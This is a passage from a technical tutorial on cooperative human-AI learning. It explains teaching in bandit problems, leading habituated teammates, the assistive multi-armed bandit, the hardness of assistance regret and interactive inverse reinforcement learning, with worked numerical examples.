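Even then, teaching may cost too much. Suppose every option pays either 1 or 0, and let p\*, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the best, good and poor options pay 1. With one turn left for each robot, the teacher should demonstrate the good option only if a single success would change the learner's mind and

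p\* − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂).

The left side is what the teacher gives up, and the right side is the probability that the demonstration succeeds times what the learner gains by switching. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, the teacher gives up 0.1 for an expected gain of 0.096, so it should take the best option.

With four rounds left in the same game, teaching can be worthwhile because the learner may use what it has learned more than once. But small differences in past results can change whether the teacher should teach. Suppose the poor option has succeeded in two of five tries. According to Stone and Kraus, the teacher should teach if the good option has succeeded in two of six tries, but not if it has succeeded in one of three, although the success rate is the same.

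More time can also make teaching worse. In another example, the three probabilities are 0.076075, 0.076 and 0.075. The learner has seen the good option succeed 3,020 times in 40,000 tries and the poor one 910 times in 12,052, so the poor one's observed success rate is higher by about six millionths. With one round left, a demonstration gives up 0.000075 for an expected gain of 0.000076, so it is barely worthwhile.

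With two rounds left, the teacher should not demonstrate the good option. Without a demonstration, the learner tries the poor option, which yields nothing 92.5% of the time, and one such failure is enough to make it switch. A demonstration usually yields nothing too, which lowers the good option's average just enough to keep the learner on the poor option even after a failure there. The pair's expected payoff is 0.303075 without the demonstration and 0.302228 with it.

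Stone and Kraus compute the teacher's best action by working backwards from the last round. This takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of rounds, because the algorithm must consider every possible record of tries and successes for both options. In a game with 15 rounds, the algorithm examined 81,600 situations and recommended teaching in 1,300 of them, or 1.6%. In general, they found that teaching was wrong in at least 90% of situations. These figures count every possible situation, however unlikely, so they don't measure how often a teacher would teach in practice.

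For payoffs that follow a bell curve, the paper gives an exact test of whether to teach only for the last round. For longer games, it compares three rules of thumb: never teach, teach whenever the learner is wrong about its options, and teach whenever it would be worthwhile if this were the last round. Each rule did better than the other two in some circumstances, so a designer can't rely on the last-round test in longer games, even as a cautious approximation.

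### Leading a partner out of a habit

The partner in the beach game learns about payoffs. A partner may also learn what to expect from its teammate, and the informed agent can then change its behaviour by changing her own. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, analyse a partner that assumes its teammate will repeat her last action and gives the best reply to it. Each pair of actions earns a shared payoff:

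| | Partner plays b₀ | Partner plays b₁ | Partner plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₀ | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a₁ | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The players have settled on a₀ and b₀, which gives them 25 per round, although a₂ and b₂ would give them 40. If the leader goes straight to a₂, the pair gets 0 once, because the partner is still replying to a₀, and 40 from then on. If she plays a₁ first, the pair gets 10, then 33, then 40 from then on. The gradual route takes one round longer to reach 40 but earns 3 more in total.

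Either route overtakes staying with a₀ in the third round, with a total of 80 or 83 compared with 75. If only two rounds remain, the leader should stay with a₀.

A partner with a longer memory is harder to lead. Suppose it replies to the average of the leader's last four actions, all of which were a₀. If she goes straight to a₂, the pair scores 0 for two rounds before the partner changes its reply, and their total payoff doesn't overtake what the old habit would have earned until the sixth round. A longer memory makes the partner less likely to overreact to an accidental action, but it also means the pair gives up more payoff when the leader teaches deliberately.

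### Humans who are still finding out what they want

So far, the informed agent has known exactly what is rewarding. People often don't. Someone who is arranging her desk, for example, may have to try several layouts before she knows which one she likes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps a person like this. There are several options, each of which pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0, and neither player knows the probabilities. Each round goes as follows:

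1. The human asks for an option, based on what she has experienced so far.
2. The robot sees her request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which option the robot chose and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

The best team doesn't always include the human who learns best on her own. In a simple strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, the human asks for the same option again if it just gave a reward of 1, and for a random other option if it gave 0. This strategy works poorly alone because she abandons even an option that gives a reward 90% of the time after about one in ten tries, so she keeps losing reward however long she plays.

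But the robot can work out every reward from her requests. If she asks again for the option the robot has just chosen, that option gave a reward of 1, and if she asks for a different one, it gave 0. The robot can therefore follow the best possible bandit strategy, as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that this team can match the lowest regret that any single player could achieve.

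They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated human in a game with four options and 50 rounds. Regret here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The best strategy without help was the *Gittins index*, a nearly optimal rule for deciding when to explore, with a regret of 3.2. The win-stay-lose-shift human and her robot together had a regret of 3.5. The table shows how much reward the robot added with each human:

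| Human's strategy | Robot trained with this strategy | Robot that assumes she knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit: favour options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| ε-greedy: best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling: choose options in proportion to the chance that they are best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
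| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot made the Gittins human slightly worse off, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. A robot that copied her requests would not have made her worse off. With perfect training, her team should therefore be about as good as the win-stay-lose-shift team. The results show that someone who learns badly alone can still be part of an excellent team, but they don't show that bad learners make better teammates in general.

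How well the robot can help depends on how much the human's requests reveal about which option is best. Chan and colleagues prove that if each of N options is equally likely to be best and the robot chooses wrongly with a probability of at most f, the human's requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about the best option. For 16 options and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 2.6 bits. In their simulations, teams whose humans revealed more about the best option in the first five rounds had lower regret (r = −0.82). Humans who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

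The robot has to take into account that the human is still learning. If it treats every request as a slightly noisy statement of what she wants, it can lock in an early mistake. Suppose she tries a new option once, has bad luck with it and goes back to her usual one. If the robot always chooses what she has requested most often, she will never get the evidence that would change her mind. Chan and colleagues show that a better robot would sometimes choose neglected options so that she can find out whether she likes them. Their trained robots did this when they could decide in each round whether to act or let the human act. The robots first explored on her behalf, then observed her choices, and finally used what they had learned.

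A robot trained for one kind of learner may also fail with another. The robot trained with the win-stay-lose-shift human lowered the ε-greedy human's reward by 0.60. The one trained with the ε-greedy human raised the reward of all four imperfect learners, though usually by less than a robot trained for each one would have. So if a designer doesn't know how users learn, the robot trained with the ε-greedy human is a more reasonable starting point than one that assumes users already know what they want.

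#### When requests stop being free

The robot makes the final choice in this game, so the human can ask for a bad option without the request itself losing reward. Chan and colleagues also tested versions in which the human's own choices take effect, either because the players take turns or because the robot must let her act to observe her. Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive in these versions because shifting to another option without good information can lose reward. The human was still easier to help when her choices revealed more.

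The 3.5 is therefore evidence for the value of clear communication, but not for giving up reward to communicate. A designer can apply this by letting users make suggestions before the system acts. For example, if a music app learns from skipped songs but lets users return to them without penalty, users can react honestly without worrying about what they might lose.

Simple programs simulated all of the humans in these experiments, and Chan and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adapts the game to humans who avoid risk, and reports that a robot with a model of this bias can correct for it and make more rational choices.

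### Assistance regret

In the beach game, the teacher knows the learner's rule in advance, and the robots trained by Chan and colleagues know the human's rule. Without such knowledge, both players may have to learn to work together while they play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this problem in a general version of the game with actions a and b. Their version allows any number of preferences and actions, and the preferences can change from round to round in any order that doesn't depend on what the players do.

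To measure how well two players do, they compare them with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen after seeing all the preferences. The human's policy lists an action for each preference, and the assistant's lists a reply for each human action. For a number α between 0 and 1, the *assistance regret* is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward of the actual players).

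Suppose the game with a and b lasts 1,000 rounds, half of them with each preference. The best fixed pair earns 1,050, and players who are stuck on a and x earn 600. With α = 1, their regret is 450. After 10,000 rounds it would be 4,500, because they never learn. If the players learn, their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

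#### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

Ideally, an algorithm would guarantee this for α = 1. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do so for any α above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of preferences and actions.

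The difficulty appears even when the human can signal without giving up any reward. Suppose she has two buttons and six possible preferences. The assistant can cook three dishes, which satisfy preferences {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. It can attach only one dish to each button, so she and the assistant have to find two dishes that together satisfy as many preferences as possible.

The best choice leaves out the dish for preferences 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the other two dishes together satisfy all six. An obvious method is to start with the dish that satisfies the most preferences and then add whichever dish helps most. This satisfies only five, because it starts with the dish for 2, 3, 4 and 5, and either of the others then adds only one.

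This is the *maximum coverage* problem. With k buttons, each step of the obvious method covers at least 1/k of the gap between what it has covered so far and the best possible total. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which is 25% for two buttons, 35% for ten, and approaches 1/e (about 37%) as k grows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a gap smaller than 1/e is NP-hard in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee could be used to solve the same hard problems.

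The limit therefore comes from having more preferences than signals, which forces the players to decide which preferences can share a signal. Informing doesn't conflict with earning here, because pressing the buttons doesn't reduce the players' reward.

The 63% is a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee in every game, but many games are much easier. The game with a and b has only 16 pairs of deterministic policies, so a computer can try them all.

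The guarantee is still useful in the game with a and b. Players stuck on a and x earn 0.6 out of a possible 1.05, or 57%, so an algorithm that guarantees 63% in the long run can't leave them there. But if a's payoff were 0.5 higher than b's instead of 0.1, the stuck players would earn 1 out of a possible 1.25, or 80%, and could stay stuck forever without violating the guarantee.

### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

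Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do find efficient algorithms that achieve the 63%. The human's algorithm and the assistant's have different jobs.

Before each round, the human runs a planner that uses all the past preferences to compute a policy for each player, and she follows her own. As in the modified Bellman update, the planner only has to choose the assistant's policy, because that determines the human's best actions. Each useful reply that the assistant adds can only help, but it helps less if the assistant already has other good replies. This pattern of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*, and algorithms for maximum coverage also rely on it.

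The assistant never sees the plan. It only has to know its own options and see the rewards. For each action the human can take, it runs a separate algorithm that learns which reply earns the highest reward. In the game with a and b, the algorithm for b would learn that y earns 1 and x earns nothing. The assistant uses a standard learning method that recovers quickly when the best reply changes.

The best reply changes whenever the human changes her plan, so she should do this rarely. Apart from a small allowance for bad luck, the total regret is at most the sum of two parts:

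- the regret of the planner itself, as if the assistant followed its half of the plan perfectly
- the reward that the assistant loses while it catches up with changes of plan

The assistant's loss grows like √(T × S), where T is the number of rounds and S is the number of plan changes. The planner changes its plan about √T times, so the loss grows like √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). With 10,000 rounds and 100 changes, this is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and the number of actions. If the human changed her plan in every round, the bound would be 10,000, or 1 per round, which is too weak to be useful.

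The planner computes a mixture of policies and then picks one at random. If it made a new random draw in every round, its plan might change even when the mixture stayed the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have it make one draw at the start and reuse that draw in every round.

#### Announcing a change of plan

The assistant loses less if the human can announce her new plan. Before the game, the players agree on a code that includes a random sequence of actions meaning "new plan", long enough that the human is very unlikely to play it by accident. When her plan changes, she plays this sequence and then uses further actions to specify the assistant's new policy. With five actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 17 rounds, 12 for the sequence and 5 for the policy.

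During an announcement, the human ignores immediate reward and makes her actions as informative as the code allows, so the players may lose all the reward available in those rounds. But the announcements replace a long period of trial and error, so regret grows like √T instead of T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. To halve the average regret per round, the players need about 4 times as many rounds with the code and 16 times as many without it. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because the assistant would have to learn by trial and error even if the human had only one action and couldn't signal anything. It is not known whether players can reach √T without agreeing on a code beforehand.

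#### What the method asks of the human

The method gives most of the computation to the human, who has to plan for both players using the whole history of her preferences, while the assistant's part is much simpler. In most products the assistant should do more of the computation, since the machine is better at it. A person could still follow the general idea by choosing a sensible way to signal what she wants and sticking to it while the assistant learns. If she abandons b just before the assistant tries y, both will have to start again.

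The guarantee also requires that the preferences don't depend on what the players have done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players may never catch up if the preferences can depend on earlier play. In their example, the human has ten possible preferences and nine free signals. After any history of play, there is a preference that the assistant will guess with a probability of at most 1/2. If such a preference comes up in every round, the players are right in at most half of the rounds, which is less than 63% of what the best fixed pair would have achieved, since that pair would have been right in at least 90%.

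This is an extreme case, but preferences do sometimes change in response to an assistant. Someone may ask for help only with the things the assistant keeps getting wrong, because she does the rest herself. The algorithms also treat each round as a complete game. In the original assistance game, one preference stays fixed over a long task, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

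### When the partner makes the human's behaviour more revealing

In the methods so far, the human is mostly responsible for making her preferences clear, but the partner can help by changing the situation in which she acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a partner that never sees the rewards and announces its policy at the start of each episode. The human then chooses her best response to that policy. If the partner's job is to unlock doors, for instance, each policy creates a different maze for her to walk through.

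Suppose a person can go to one of three places, A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her. Her partner knows this order and the values of A and C, but not the value of B. If she can choose any of the three, she goes to A, and the partner learns nothing about B. Suppose the partner instead offers her a sure route to B or a route that leads to A half the time and otherwise to C. The uncertain route is worth 5, so she goes to B, and the partner learns that B is worth at least 5. If it then raises the chance of reaching A to 70%, the uncertain route is worth 7 and she takes it, so B is worth at most 7. The partner now knows that B is worth between 5 and 7, which it could never have learned by watching her choose freely among all three.

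Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the human responds optimally and the partner can arrange the effects of her actions however it likes, some arrangement will make her behaviour reveal the whole reward function except its scale and zero point. Those don't affect what either player should do. Ordinary IRL can't generally recover this much, because it uses behaviour from a single environment. But the theorem only shows that such an arrangement exists. To be sure of choosing it, the partner would already need to know the reward function, and real partners can't rearrange the world at will.

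Their practical algorithm is simpler because the partner doesn't calculate how much it will learn. In each episode, the partner picks a reward function at random from those that fit everything the human has done so far, and follows the policy that would be best if that function were the true one. If her response is inconsistent with the function, the partner rules it out. The partner still gets new information because its mistakes keep putting the human in new situations.

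Average regret falls to zero if every mistake that leads to a poor joint policy can also show up in the human's response. This condition fails, for example, if the partner wrongly believes that B is better than A and locks the way to A. The human then has to go to B, and the partner takes this as confirmation and keeps the door locked. Like the players stuck on a and x, the two will continue to earn less than they could, and their ordinary play won't reveal this.

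Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the approach with simulated humans in randomly generated problems and in a maze game. In the maze, the players move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. The partner can unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step, and only the human knows where the rewards are. After a few episodes, the partner had much lower regret than a partner that had applied IRL to the human's response to a single random policy.

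Another experiment used a Boltzmann-rational human whose consistency the partner didn't know. The partner could see only the path she took, not her whole policy. Repeated observations in the same maze helped, but the same number of observations in different mazes helped much more. These results are averages over only five or ten runs, without human participants.

This approach requires less of the human than teaching does. She only has to respond well to the current situation, and the partner loses reward when its experiments fail. But she needs to know the partner's policy before she acts, which is easy with a map of open doors and much harder with a complicated assistant. The partner also interprets her literally, so it may misread a detour she takes to teach it.
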